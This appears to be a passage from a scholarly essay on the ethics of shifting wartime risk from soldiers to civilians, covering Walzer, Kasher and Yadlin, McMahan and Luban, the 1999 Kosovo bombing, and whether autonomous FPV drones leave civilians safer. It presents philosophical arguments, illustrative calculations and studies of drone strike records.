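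Better machines could also strengthen the case for policing. Simpson argues that if technology made soldiers almost invulnerable, they could arrest their enemies and stay safe, and his objection to Kahn would fail. It would also fail if a robot could walk up to an armed man, wait for him to shoot first and then detain him, because its owners could no longer say that capturing him was too dangerous. Today's strike drones can't arrest anyone, but a state that spends heavily on killing without risk to its soldiers should also be asked how much it has spent on finding safe ways to capture people.

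## How much risk soldiers owe to civilians

An operator who attacks from complete safety may do no wrong to the enemy soldier he kills, but he can still wrong civilians if he makes himself safer by putting them in more danger. Reducing one group's danger in a way that increases another's is called risk transfer. Supporters of the argument from force protection assume that automating the terminal phase wrongs nobody else, so they have to say how much danger soldiers may shift onto civilians.

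Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force*, set out three answers: a state's own soldiers come first, civilians come first whatever their nationality, or all lives count equally. The law does not clearly establish which applies. Protocol I doesn't specify how dangerous to soldiers a precaution must be before it stops being "feasible". Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, notes that some delegations at the treaty talks wanted "feasible" to take into account the success of military operations. The ICRC's commentary rejected that reading as too broad.

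### Walzer and the cellars

The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, lets an attacker cause harm that he foresees but does not intend, provided that the target is legitimate and the harm is not disproportionate. Michael Walzer thinks soldiers can satisfy this doctrine too easily, since a gunner could do so just by thinking about the tank and not about the family beside it. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, he adds that soldiers must actively try to avoid harming civilians and must accept some risk to themselves to do so.

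Walzer's example is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War whose job was to throw grenades into French cellars where Germans might be hiding. Richards worried that civilians might be there instead, so he shouted a warning before each throw, which meant that any Germans inside could have come out shooting. Walzer considered this "simply" fighting well rather than heroism, and thought it was what we expect of soldiers.

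A drone pilot can face a similar choice. If he sees movement behind a cellar door, he can dive the drone at once or circle for another minute to see who comes out. Waiting gives the enemy more time to trace his signal. Under Walzer's rule, he should usually wait.

Some of the danger comes before anyone launches a drone. Walzer points out in a later preface, which Hall quotes, that good air attacks depend on information from the ground, and that collecting it is "a dangerous business". Software that steers a drone for its last few hundred metres doesn't provide information about who is in the building.

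Walzer does not say exactly how much risk soldiers must accept. In 2009 he and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit wrote that soldiers need not take suicidal risks, or risks that would make the mission impossibly difficult. Some cases are clear even without an exact limit. In Haaretz (2026), Walzer described television pictures from the recent war in Gaza, which showed an Israeli strike bringing down a building of six or seven storeys. A military spokesman said a Hamas observation unit had been on the roof. Walzer thought this obviously did not justify destroying 40 apartments.

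### Kasher and Yadlin's ranking

Many people think rules like Walzer's require soldiers to take too much risk. *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2011) reports that the emphasis on sparing civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq drew heavy criticism for this reason, although its author considers bearing risk an essential part of being a soldier.

The philosopher Asa Kasher and Major General Amos Yadlin developed the best-known alternative for the Israeli army in 2005. As Luban summarises their ranking, an army should give most weight to the safety of its own state's civilians and of anyone else under the state's effective control, which roughly means anyone in a place the state governs and can enforce its authority. The army's own soldiers come next, and foreign civilians outside the state's control come last.

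McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, uses the term "the priority of combatants" for the thesis that soldiers may raise the risk to foreign civilians in order to lower their own.

Kasher and Yadlin's main reason is that a soldier is "a citizen in uniform", and in Israel often a conscript. The state has a duty to protect his life and must be able to justify endangering it. In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, Kasher and Yadlin (2016) accept that defending the country justifies sending him into battle, but think the state cannot justify extra risk that he takes only to reduce harm to people living next to the enemy, in a place the state doesn't govern. They add that fighters who hide among civilians bear most of the responsibility for the danger.

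They deny wanting soldiers to face no risk. Armies must still obey the rule of proportionality, and should try to reduce civilian harm further in ways that do not endanger soldiers. During the Gaza war of 2008–09, for example, Israel made more than 150,000 telephone calls warning people to leave.

They also find "some risk" too vague to serve as an order, because thousands of soldiers have to coordinate and commanders can't each decide how much risk to accept. This is a fair practical objection, but an army can meet it by writing common rules of engagement, as it does for other decisions that call for judgement.

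The 2016 article also compares two armies that treat the enemy and its civilians equally well, one from a democracy that respects its soldiers' lives and one from a dictatorship that uses its soldiers as cannon fodder. Kasher and Yadlin are surely right that the democracy behaves better. But it behaves better because it doesn't waste its soldiers' lives, and that doesn't show that it may protect them by putting foreign civilians at greater risk.

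McMahan gives a similar answer to the phrase "citizen in uniform". Nobody in this debate claims that a soldier's life is less precious than a civilian's, but if the two are equally precious, that is no reason to put the soldier's life first.

### The captured kibbutz

Margalit and Walzer answered Kasher and Yadlin with a series of cases, which Luban retells. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, captures an Israeli kibbutz near the border, and Israeli soldiers have to retake it. If the people trapped inside are Israelis, everyone agrees that the soldiers must accept some danger to avoid killing them. In other versions, the people inside are American visitors who came to support Israel, or American protesters who came to oppose it. In the last version, the residents escaped in time and Hezbollah brought in Lebanese villagers as human shields.

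Margalit and Walzer think the soldiers should take the same risks in all four cases. It would be strange for an Israeli soldier to throw his grenade more freely because the woman in the cellar had an American passport, or because she disliked his government.

In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin called these cases a straw man. They said that the kibbutz is under Israeli control because it is in Israel, so their own principles would protect everyone in it. Margalit and Walzer replied that an army that controlled the kibbutz would not have to attack it.

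Kasher and Yadlin can answer that a state may keep control of a place while it fights there, as police do during a siege. Even so, control seems to be the wrong test. It helps decide who should run the schools and catch burglars, but it doesn't explain why an army should be less careful about whom its shells kill in places it doesn't control.

Shlomo Avineri, an Israeli political scientist, objected that no democratic leader would endanger his soldiers to defend enemy civilians as he would to defend his own people. Margalit and Walzer agreed that a state doesn't owe foreign civilians the same defense as its own. Israel sent commandos to Entebbe in Uganda in 1976 to free hostages, and it had no duty to do the same for the citizens of other countries. But an army that attacks creates the danger itself. Luban compares a soldier who takes less care with foreign civilians to a motorist who drives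 less carefully abroad because the pedestrians aren't his countrymen.

The value of warnings is also disputed. Margalit and Walzer recalled that American forces in Vietnam told civilians to leave certain zones and then fired freely into them. Some people stayed because they were ill, were caring for someone ill, or had nowhere to go. An army therefore has to check who is still there, which may put soldiers at risk.

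In the same exchange of letters as Avineri, the Israeli historian Zeev Sternhell described a case from Gaza. In January 2009, tank shells hit the home of a doctor, Ezzeldeen Abu al-Aish, and killed three of his daughters and a niece. The defence ministry blamed him for not having left. Soldiers had seen figures on the third floor whom they suspected of directing sniper fire from another building, but Sternhell argued that the local commander could not have known who they were. Sternhell blamed Kasher and Yadlin's doctrine, though the incident alone can't prove that the doctrine was responsible. It does show that warning civilians to leave settles little if the army treats everyone who remains as a suspect.

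### Why McMahan rejects the priority of combatants

McMahan agrees with Margalit and Walzer's conclusion but thinks it needs better arguments. He considers only soldiers with a just cause, because he finds it absurd that aggressors could be entitled to kill extra civilians for their own safety.

He first argues that a state's duty to its soldiers cannot give them new permissions, just as a mother's duty to protect her son gives him no extra right to harm bystanders. Kasher and Yadlin's argument also implies that fighters with no state that owes them protection could never claim this priority, however just their cause.

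McMahan gives two main reasons why soldiers should take on extra risk. The first is that it is their job. Suppose a gang is beating a man and a police officer can stop it in two ways. One is safe for her but will injure the victim, though less badly than the gang would. The other will injure only her, and less severely. McMahan thinks the officer should accept the injury herself, whereas a passer-by would be free to choose the safe way. He believes most conscripts in a just war have the same duty as volunteers, because they had a duty to serve when their country needed them.

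His other reason is that killing is generally worse than letting someone die. A soldier who calls in an air strike on a building to avoid a dangerous assault kills the family inside, whereas if he dies making the assault, it is the enemy who kills him. Most people accept that someone may save himself instead of two strangers, but not by an act that kills even one innocent bystander.

McMahan also thinks it matters who gains from the fighting. He imagines a war to protect people from their own government, which is about to shoot 50 of 100 prisoners, chosen at random. The rescuers can stop this in a way that will kill five of the prisoners or in a way that will kill five foreigners who have nothing to do with the war. He thinks they should choose the first. It raises each prisoner's chance of survival from 50 to 95 percent, so every prisoner has reason to want it, while the foreigners would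 be put in danger without gaining anything.

### Luban's exchange rate

Luban, a law professor at Georgetown, starts from the equal worth of soldiers' and civilians' lives. He compares two ways of fighting in a city, one from close up and the other with artillery, aircraft or drones. The distant method makes soldiers safer and civilians less safe. He divides the added risk to civilians by the risk that soldiers avoid, and calls the result the risk transfer ratio:

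**risk transfer ratio = added risk to civilians ÷ risk removed from soldiers**

If the ratio of the risk soldiers impose on civilians to the risk they avoid themselves is above one, they are treating their own lives as worth more than civilians' lives. Luban thinks this is always wrong.

Luban applies the ratio to Richards, with invented numbers. If a cellar holds Germans, a warning gives Richards a 50 percent chance of death or injury. If it holds civilians, a grenade thrown without warning is certain to kill or injure them. When only one cellar in ten holds Germans, warning every cellar exposes Richards to a 5 percent risk per cellar. Luban puts the ratio at 20 to one, but he overlooks that only nine cellars in ten hold civilians. With one civilian in each of those cellars, the ratio is 18 to one. It falls to one to one when two thirds of the cellars hold Germans, and beyond that point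 a warning adds more risk for Richards than it removes for civilians.

The size of the risk matters as well as the ratio. Luban thinks a 5 percent chance of death or injury may not be too much to ask of a soldier, but 50 percent would be. He also thinks soldiers may owe civilians *more* than equal treatment, because the soldiers' own weapons create the danger and taking risks for others is part of the profession. He asked about this with several American officers who had fought in Iraq and taught military ethics at West Point. One insisted that a soldier "must not treat his own life as more valuable" than a civilian's. Luban admits that such a small group can't speak for the army.

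He believes that the law also sets a limit of one to one. If one tactic would save ten more soldiers than another but bring no other military advantage, in his view the law forbids choosing it when it is expected to kill more than ten additional civilians. This is stricter than Protocol I's ban on "excessive" harm, since another lawyer could argue that eleven deaths are more than ten but not excessive. McMahan doesn't think proportionality settles the matter. Two attacks can both be proportionate and still divide the danger differently between soldiers and civilians, so he argues that just war theory needs a new principle for dividing it.

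Luban's comparison assumes that fighting from a distance is less discriminating. In 2011 he mentioned drones that might reverse this but set them aside as science fiction. A small drone with a camera can now show soldiers the inside of some cellars like those Richards could only shout into.

### Kosovo from 15,000 feet

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling the Albanians of Kosovo. For part of the campaign its aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres) to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and no allied personnel died in combat.

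Luban writes that the air strikes killed more than a thousand civilians, and perhaps several thousand, but gives no source. Human Rights Watch, which investigated in Yugoslavia afterwards, counted about 500 civilian deaths in 90 incidents. Some of the dead were people NATO had come to protect. On 14 April, American F-16s attacked a column of vehicles near Djakovica and killed about 70 Albanians who were fleeing their homes.

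A committee set up by the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's air campaign and reported in 2000. It found nothing inherently unlawful about flying too high for enemy air defences, but said commanders still had to take practicable steps to tell military targets from civilian ones. The committee accepted that pilots at 15,000 feet might not have been able to check a target by eye, but thought modern technology had allowed NATO to meet this duty in the great majority of cases. It acknowledged that crews flying so high and fast could hardly tell civilian from military vehicles in the column near Djakovica, but did not find the crews or their commanders reckless enough to justify criminal charges. It recommended no investigation of the campaign.

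The committee was advising a prosecutor, so it did not have to decide whether NATO had shared the danger fairly. McMahan thinks NATO had not. In his view, the Albanians stood to gain from the war, so pilots were entitled to leave some of the risk with them. But NATO gave its own forces "virtually absolute priority", and he thinks the forces' professional duty and the wrong of killing ruled that out.

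McMahan's moral principle is plausible, but the facts are less certain. Five hundred civilian deaths and no allied ones do not give a risk transfer ratio of 500 to zero, because the ratio depends on how many of those civilians would have lived if the pilots had flown lower, and how many pilots would have died. Height made no difference to some of the worst mistakes, such as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, where planners had the wrong location for their target. Djakovica is much better evidence for McMahan, because the crews might well have seen that they were attacking refugees if they had looked from closer.

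Accepting more risk was also politically difficult. Luban thinks President Clinton would not have intervened if intervention had required ground troops, because the American public would not have tolerated the losses. A supporter of high-altitude bombing could say that keeping pilots safe was therefore necessary for victory. Luban replies that, by that reasoning, the most fainthearted countries would have the widest permission to kill foreign civilians. In *Arguments against Drone Warfare*, van der Linden (2016) sees a similar danger in remote-controlled drones, which he thinks encourage governments to put their troops' safety above that of civilians.

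### Five civilians for one operator

Suppose a commander with a just cause wants to destroy a mortar in a foreign village. A remotely controlled drone and an automated one are equally likely to succeed. Automating the strike reduces expected operator deaths by 0.2 and increases expected civilian deaths by one, perhaps because nobody can divert the drone at the last moment. Over five such strikes, the commander should expect to save one operator and kill five more civilians, so Luban's ratio is five.

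None of these authors wrote about this case, but their arguments imply fairly clear answers. The last column assumes that the strike is meant to rescue the villagers.

| Author | Villagers who gain nothing from the strike | Villagers whom the strike rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Margalit and Walzer | Keep the pilot in control, unless the danger to the crew is close to suicidal | The same |
| Kasher and Yadlin | Automate if the harm is proportionate and the army has tried to warn people | The same, unless they are the state's own citizens or under its control; then keep the pilot |
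| McMahan | Keep the pilot in control | The crew may leave some of the risk with them, but probably not this much |
| Luban | Do not automate, because the ratio is above one | The same |

Kasher and Yadlin's answer depends heavily on proportionality. They count the operators' safety as part of the military advantage, so automating makes it easier to justify a given number of civilian deaths. Their ranking sets no maximum ratio of civilian lives to soldiers' lives, and it would not clearly rule out five to one, or even ten to one if the mortar were important enough.

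Kasher and Yadlin's ranking would be stricter in Ukraine than it first appears. Most civilians near a Russian position in occupied Ukraine are Ukrainian citizens, so under this ranking a Ukrainian crew should accept the extra danger there, but would not have to in a village across the Russian border. Margalit, Walzer and Luban would have the crew take the same care in both places.

The risks in the example are very high. If four people share the 0.2 expected deaths, each has a 5 percent chance of dying per strike, and after 14 strikes each is more likely to be dead than alive. No army could ask its crews to accept that risk for long. But the ratio of added civilian deaths to operators saved is still five if the strike saves only 0.002 operators and adds 0.01 civilian deaths. Each crew member then avoids a risk of one in 2,000, and Walzer's requirement to accept some danger is much easier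 to meet.

Even when the danger is too great to ask of the crew, that alone does not justify the commander in automating the strike. Luban thinks an army facing such a choice should protect its soldiers by calling off the operation. The commander might instead wait until the mortar moves, or use a fibre-optic drone.

Measuring risk per person instead of by total deaths can reverse the result. Suppose that 100 people live in the village and share the added danger equally. Each villager's risk of death rises by one percentage point, while each crew member's falls by five points. The risk imposed on each villager is then only one fifth of the risk each crew member avoids. Luban does not clearly separate these two measures, but his legal limit compares the number of deaths, which seems right. Otherwise a weapon would become more acceptable the more people it endangered, even if it killed the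 same number.

McMahan accepts a version of the argument that a trained pilot is worth more than one life because he will protect others. If a just side would lose the war without its soldiers, and more innocent people would then die, it may have to protect soldiers even if this harms some civilians. He adds that this reason would apply equally if the civilians were its own. Whether a commander would accept the same harm to his own side's civilians is a good test of whether he really believes the argument.

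Luban considers it make-believe to count the lives a soldier may save later. If we count them, we must do the same for the civilian, who may be a surgeon. Such predictions are less speculative for drone pilots than for most soldiers, because armies record what the pilots hit. But an army can train a new pilot in about five months, so saving a pilot preserves only the extra protection he would provide during that time, and five deaths is a lot to accept for that.

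### When the villagers are the people being rescued

Now suppose the mortar crew is about to shell the village and will kill half of its 100 people. A strike by remote control would save everyone, while an automated strike would save all but one on average. Every villager's chance of survival therefore rises from 50 percent to 99 percent with automation, or to 100 percent with remote control.

McMahan's answer changes more than anyone else's when the villagers are the people being rescued. If the rescuers were private volunteers with no duty to help, he would let them choose the method that is safer for themselves, and the villagers would have reason to be grateful. But soldiers do have a duty to help, and they would be killing one of the people they came to save. They may leave some of the danger with the villagers, but a method that kills five villagers for each operator it saves would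 leave the villagers with most of it. McMahan gives no exact limit, so a defender of automation could argue for a somewhat higher ratio here than in a village of bystanders.

The argument for automation is stronger if the government will not send a crew close enough to fly the drone by hand. The villagers will then get either an automated strike or no strike, and all of them should want the strike. McMahan offers a practical reason for some leniency here: states will rescue fewer people if the law makes their soldiers bear all the risk. But a government can abuse this reasoning by announcing that it will accept no casualties and then acting as if it had no choice. Different questions arise if an automated strike would be safer for the villagers than a piloted one.

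McMahan's allowance for rescuers mostly does not apply when soldiers defend their own country. Ukrainian soldiers and civilians both gain from stopping the invasion, so the civilians do not owe the soldiers a special share of the risk in return for being defended. The soldiers still have a professional duty to take risks, and any civilians killed would be killed by their weapons. The people they might hit also include their own family, friends and neighbours, which McMahan counts as a further reason for the soldiers to take the risk themselves.

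## The test that civilians must end up safer

If automated strikes were safer for civilians as well as for operators, commanders would not have to weigh one group's lives against the other's. Simpson and Müller base their defence of autonomous weapons on this possibility. It is probably the strongest argument for automation, because civilians would not have to give up any safety to protect soldiers.

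The American roboticist Ronald Arkin holds that robots may fight if fewer people die than when humans fight. Simpson and Müller require more, because a lower death toll can still involve an injustice to the people who die, and just war theory does not let an army victimise a few people merely because this helps many others.

### How reliable a weapon has to be

Simpson and Müller start from ordinary engineering. Nobody can build a bridge that will survive every possible flood, so someone has to decide what it must withstand, such as 100 years of use and vehicles of up to five tons. Simpson and Müller call the reliability that a system morally ought to have its tolerance level. It depends on how valuable the system is, what extra reliability would cost, how bad a failure would be and who would suffer. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a well-built bridge, people may die without anyone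 being to blame.

A single strike, whether it kills a farmer or harms no civilians, is not enough to tell whether a weapon that chooses its own targets makes too many mistakes. That takes the records of many strikes, just as judging a drug can take the records of many patients. The malaria drug mefloquine, for example, makes some people hallucinate. If regulators accept this in one patient in 1,000, they need the records of a great many patients to tell whether the drug stays within that limit.

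Under a *strict* tolerance level, which allows no failures, someone would be to blame for every civilian an autonomous weapon mistook for a soldier. Simpson and Müller reject this standard, and suggest that a weapon that attacked one civilian for every 100 combatants could be permissible. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from ICRAC, a group that campaigns against such weapons, also accepts that the law cannot require perfection from machines when humans are incapable of it. The dispute is therefore about how much risk is acceptable.

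### Four ways to share a risk

Simpson and Müller take the case for strictness seriously. A country that sends machines to war keeps its own soldiers out of danger and exposes foreign civilians to the machines' mistakes. The civilians never agreed to this risk and seem to get nothing in return. They are like the Rats, Moles and Badgers in a version of *The Wind in the Willows* where only Toads have cars and everyone else walks.

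Simpson and Müller use an example from the philosopher James Lenman to show when such a change is fair. In it, each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. Lenman compared policies E and F, and Simpson and Müller added G and H.

| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
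| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 |

Policy F saves nine more people than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before, so that everyone else can be safer. Lenman thinks whoever imposes a risk must be able to justify it to each person who bears it. Those million people have good reason to object to F.

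Policy G is unequal too, but it raises nobody's risk. Half the population escapes the danger and the other half faces half the original risk. H is fairer because the same number of people die as under G but everyone shares the risk equally, so a government should choose H if it can. If it can't, rejecting G would leave the second group in more danger just to stop the first group from gaining more.

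Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could work like policy G. The soldiers they replace would escape the danger of fighting, and foreign civilians would face less danger than before. The civilians would gain because the alternative is a war fought by human soldiers, who also kill civilians. Similarly, a new dam could burst and drown the villagers below it, but they are still safer with the dam if floods were more likely to drown them without it.

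This reasoning leads to two conditions. The machines must put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as is technically feasible. Simpson and Müller reject putting combatants' safety ahead of civilians', so a weapon that fails the first condition is impermissible however many soldiers it saves. A weapon that meets both could still be wrong to use, for instance if it made governments too ready to go to war.

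### Safer than what?

An "all-human" force can attack a mortar with infantry, a crewed aircraft or an FPV drone flown by a pilot. Suppose that 100 attacks on mortars would kill two civilians with infantry, three with piloted drones, four with autonomous drones and ten with crewed aircraft. Autonomous drones would then be much safer for civilians than crewed aircraft, but more dangerous than infantry or piloted drones.

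Human soldiers sometimes set a low standard. Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, cites a 2006 US military report on troops in Iraq, in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines thought that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. In the same report, 4 percent of soldiers and 7 percent of marines admitted to having harmed a non-combatant unnecessarily. Heller (2023) predicts that machines will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers ever have. Schwarz and Renic, in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), firmly disagree that autonomous weapons would bring such an improvement.

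Even if Heller is right about infantry, it doesn't follow that software would do better than a drone pilot, who is not under fire. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, also doubts that machines can replace soldiers like for like, especially where the machines would have to tell combatants from civilians. If infantry still have to clear a village, its residents face the infantry's mistakes as well as the machines'.

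An autonomous drone passes this test more easily when the alternative is a bomb. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians among the soldiers inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small autonomous drone with a gun would kill all the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that an attacker with only these two options must use the drone. That seems right, but the autonomous version might be the wrong choice if a person could steer the same drone and tell a mop from a rifle.

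*The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) recommends comparing autonomous weapons with existing ones in realistic scenarios. This is sensible, but what an army would realistically do can be a bad standard. If an army habitually shells villages, almost any drone will look humane beside its artillery. The fairest baseline is the least harmful method the army could reasonably use against the same target. For most FPV strikes in Ukraine, that is another small drone controlled by a person.

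Compared with that baseline, even terminal guidance could make civilians safer or less safe. It can stop a drone that has lost its link from hitting something at random, but it may also continue an attack that a pilot would have called off. The overall effect depends on how often links fail and how often civilians appear in the last few seconds before impact.

Supporters of automation also have to use the same baseline for soldiers and civilians. In the mortar example, replacing an infantry assault with autonomous drones may save many soldiers, but it doubles civilian deaths. Replacing crewed aircraft with the drones cuts civilian deaths by more than half, but may save few aircrew. Counting the soldiers saved by the first change together with the civilians saved by the second would be misleading.

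### Per strike or per war?

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes with piloted drones and kills three civilians per 100 strikes, or 30 in all. Automation lowers the rate to two per 100. But strikes now need fewer people and put them in less danger, so the army carries out 2,500 and kills 50 civilians. Total civilian deaths rise by two thirds even though the rate per strike falls by a third. Civilians would have ended up safer only if the army had carried out fewer than 1,500 strikes.

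Simpson and Müller define the baseline as civilians' risk of unjust death from an all-human force's *operations*, not from a single attack, which favours counting the whole campaign. Counting this way also fits what matters to someone living near the front, her chance of surviving the war. If 100,000 people share the risk equally, each person's chance of dying in a strike has risen from 30 in 100,000 to 50 in 100,000, so the weapon fails the first condition.

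A supporter might reply that commanders ordered the extra strikes and must justify each one separately. Perhaps those 1,500 strikes destroyed artillery that would have killed 40 civilians. Total civilian deaths would then have fallen from 70 to 50. This is a good reply if the strikes protected the same people they endangered. But if the artillery was shelling a town on the other side of the front, the strikes made one group of civilians safer by putting another in more danger, as policy F does.

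The right way to count harm to civilians depends on who is deciding. A commander with one target and two kinds of drone should compare the risk per strike. A government deciding whether to equip its army with autonomous drones should estimate the total harm, including harm from any strikes it would not otherwise carry out. Leveringhaus gives a reason to be cautious about that estimate. He worries that armies trust precise weapons so much that they use them in crowded places where accidents are bound to happen.

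When many drones miss, the risk per strike can mean the risk per launch or the risk per target hit. Suppose a piloted drone has a 1 percent chance of killing a civilian per launch, and a crew needs five launches on average to hit a target. A drone with terminal guidance has a 2 percent chance per launch, but the crew needs only 1.25 launches. The guided drone is twice as dangerous to civilians per launch but half as dangerous per target hit (2.5 percent against 5 percent). Anyone who publishes a civilian casualty rate for these drones should say which risk it measures.

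### Civilians who resemble targets

Average risk can fall while some people's risk rises sharply. Wood notes that some anti-tank weapons find vehicles by their sound or ground vibrations, and may therefore attack farm or construction machinery. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 people near the front work with such machines, and an army replaces its piloted drones with autonomous ones that search for armoured vehicles.

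| Group | Deaths with piloted drones | Deaths with autonomous drones |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people who work with heavy machinery | 3 | 9 |
| 90,000 other people | 27 | 9 |
| Everyone | 30 | 18 |

Total deaths fall by 40 percent, so the weapon seems to meet the first condition easily. But people who work with heavy machinery are three times as likely to die as before. As under policy F, the farmers have the same complaint as Lenman's million people.

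Simpson and Müller apply their first condition to a country's non-combatants as a group. But their defence of policy G relies on its leaving *nobody* worse off, and Lenman's principle requires a justification to each person. To be consistent, they should apply the condition to each civilian, or at least to each group with a different expected level of risk, which makes it much harder to meet.

Their own examples show the difficulty. They suggested in 2015 that autonomous weapons could patrol areas where Islamic State was active and attack only pick-up trucks with heavy guns mounted on the back. Such a weapon might mistake a builder's load of pipes for a gun, so he would be in more danger than a neighbour who drives a small car. People can also be in danger because of where they are. Horowitz points out that the Israeli Harpy, a missile that circles until it detects a certain type of radar,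 will attack the radar whether it stands on a military base or on top of a school.

A rule against ever raising anyone's risk would prevent armies from making almost any change in tactics. Bombing bridges instead of railway stations, for example, raises the risk to people who live beside bridges. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that a ban on imposing any risk would rule out much of ordinary life, so a slight increase for a few people may sometimes be acceptable. Tripling the farmers' risk is not a slight increase, though, and the army could avoid it by keeping the drones away from farmland or having a person confirm each vehicle.

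### A machine with no life to lose

Wood's *The Problem with Killer Robots* sets out an argument for autonomous weapons, drawing partly on Arkin's work. Because a machine has no life to protect, it can hesitate when a soldier might die for doing so. If it cannot tell whether a boy is holding a rifle or a toy, it can wait, or move closer and look again. If the enemy destroys it in the meantime, its owners lose only money. Civilians could therefore benefit even if the machine's judgement were no better than a soldier's.

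Remotely controlled drones already have much of this advantage, because nobody is on board. Near the front, however, a pilot who waits is easier to trace. The crew of an autonomous drone could leave after launching it, which would remove one reason to hurry. But an FPV drone's battery lasts only minutes, and while the drone waits, a mortar crew may be firing at the infantry the drone was supposed to protect. The drone will also hold back only if its software makes it do so, and a commander who wants more hits has a reason to prefer a setting that makes it hold back less.

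Wood uses the argument against its supporters. If a machine can aim better than any human and take more risks, it should usually be able to disable enemy soldiers without killing them, for example by shooting them in the leg. The law forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Wood concludes that such a machine should not be lethal unless its makers can show that lethality brings a significant military advantage and that a person could not make the lethal decisions instead.

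He grants machines these abilities only for the sake of argument, and accepts that some of the wounded would die. His 2025 article is about a much cruder machine, and in it he accepts a lethal machine because the alternative is a bomb.

Wood also considers the objection that nobody can fire a missile non-lethally, which is equally true of an FPV drone full of explosive. He answers that small drones with light guns might be more effective for the money than a Hellfire missile, which cost about $117,000. That does not help much with FPVs, which are already cheap. He also argues that a machine should need a human's permission for any action it predicts will be lethal, and should not take that action if it can't reach a human. Under this rule, an FPV that selects its own targets would have to break off its attack when the enemy jams its link, unless someone had given permission in advance. A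 drone with terminal guidance could continue, because a person has already approved its target.

Less lethal force would matter most to civilians whom a machine mistakes for soldiers. A farmer shot in the leg is more likely to survive than one hit by an explosive drone. Simpson and Müller's second condition therefore supports less lethal weapons wherever they would work, even if enemy soldiers have no right to such restraint.

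### How low is low enough?

The second condition is stricter than it looks. Simpson and Müller say that the risk to civilians must be as low as is "technologically feasible", but they also describe this as taking reasonable precautions. Suppose a better camera would halve a drone's mistakes and double its price from $500 to $1,000. The camera is clearly feasible, so the army must buy it if feasibility is the standard. If the standard is reasonable precautions, a poor country fighting for survival might have an excuse not to.

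Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, draw on a British safety principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which leaves more room to consider cost. They would class weapons as broadly acceptable, acceptable under certain conditions, or unacceptable. They also want the assessment to consider especially vulnerable people, such as those who cannot afford to leave the area or who depend on medical devices.

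An army can also make a drone safer for civilians by setting its software to attack only when it identifies a target with high confidence. The drone will then spare more civilians but miss more enemy soldiers, so the crew has to launch more often to achieve the same result, which puts the crew in more danger. Commanders can therefore decide how to divide the benefits of automation between crews and civilians. Simpson and Müller thought that an equal division like policy H was impossible because machines would free soldiers from risk entirely. But FPV crews are still at risk, so something closer to H may be available, and by Simpson and Müller's reasoning commanders should then prefer it to G.

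Someone must also measure the risk before the weapon enters service. Zając (2024), in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, opposes a general ban but thinks that whoever wants to use a particular weapon must show that it complies with the law of war, using tests that realistically replicate its intended use. Some uses, such as air combat in a zone closed to civilian traffic, should pass easily. Zając suspects that many designs based on machine learning will fail, and that for a time all of them may fail. He warns that manufacturers and armies may then press for lower standards.

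A weapon's test results in one place may be a poor guide to its performance in another. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), another article by Wood, points out that even a rifle has no single reliability score. It jams more often in a sandy desert than in a laboratory, and less often if a trained marine looks after it. Wood would therefore compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones, for a particular task in particular surroundings. A drone could also work as designed and still kill the wrong people, as a Harpy would if it attacked the radar on the school.

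Blanchard and colleagues would also consider the quality of the evidence. If an army estimates that a drone will rarely hit the wrong target but has little data to support this, regulators should treat the risk as higher than the estimate.

It also matters who sets the standard. Simpson and Müller leave this mainly to governments, with international organisations holding badly run states to account. But the government that approves a drone answers to the soldiers it protects and their families, while the civilians at risk often live in another country. Blanchard and colleagues would let a wider forum decide how much risk is tolerable, and they include civilian populations and humanitarian organisations among its stakeholders. They admit it is hard to say who belongs to the community whose tolerance should count, but on Lenman's principle it must include the people living under the drones.

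## What the record of strikes shows about civilian harm

Simpson and Müller's condition is that civilians must end up safer, and whether a weapon meets it depends on what happens in actual strikes. The longest record comes from remotely controlled American drones. Their crews were out of danger, but people still made every decision, so the record shows how civilians fare when attackers no longer have to fear for themselves.

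### Afghanistan and Pakistan

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, used classified records to compare strikes by drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. The public summary of his study, *Drone Strikes* (2013), reported that a drone strike was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties. Strikes that did harm civilians harmed about the same number of them with either type of aircraft.

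Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, who then ran a group that campaigns to protect civilians in war, wrote in *Changing of the Guard* (2013) that one reason for the difference was that drone crews had less training in how to avoid civilian harm. If the main cause was training rather than the aircraft itself, better training could remove much of the difference.

The summary gives a ratio but not the number of incidents behind it. Attacks that harm civilians are a small minority, so a tenfold difference could rest on few cases. Drones and jets may also have flown different kinds of missions. If drones mostly targeted individuals in villages while jets mostly bombed fighters in open country, drone strikes would have harmed civilians more often even with identical crews.

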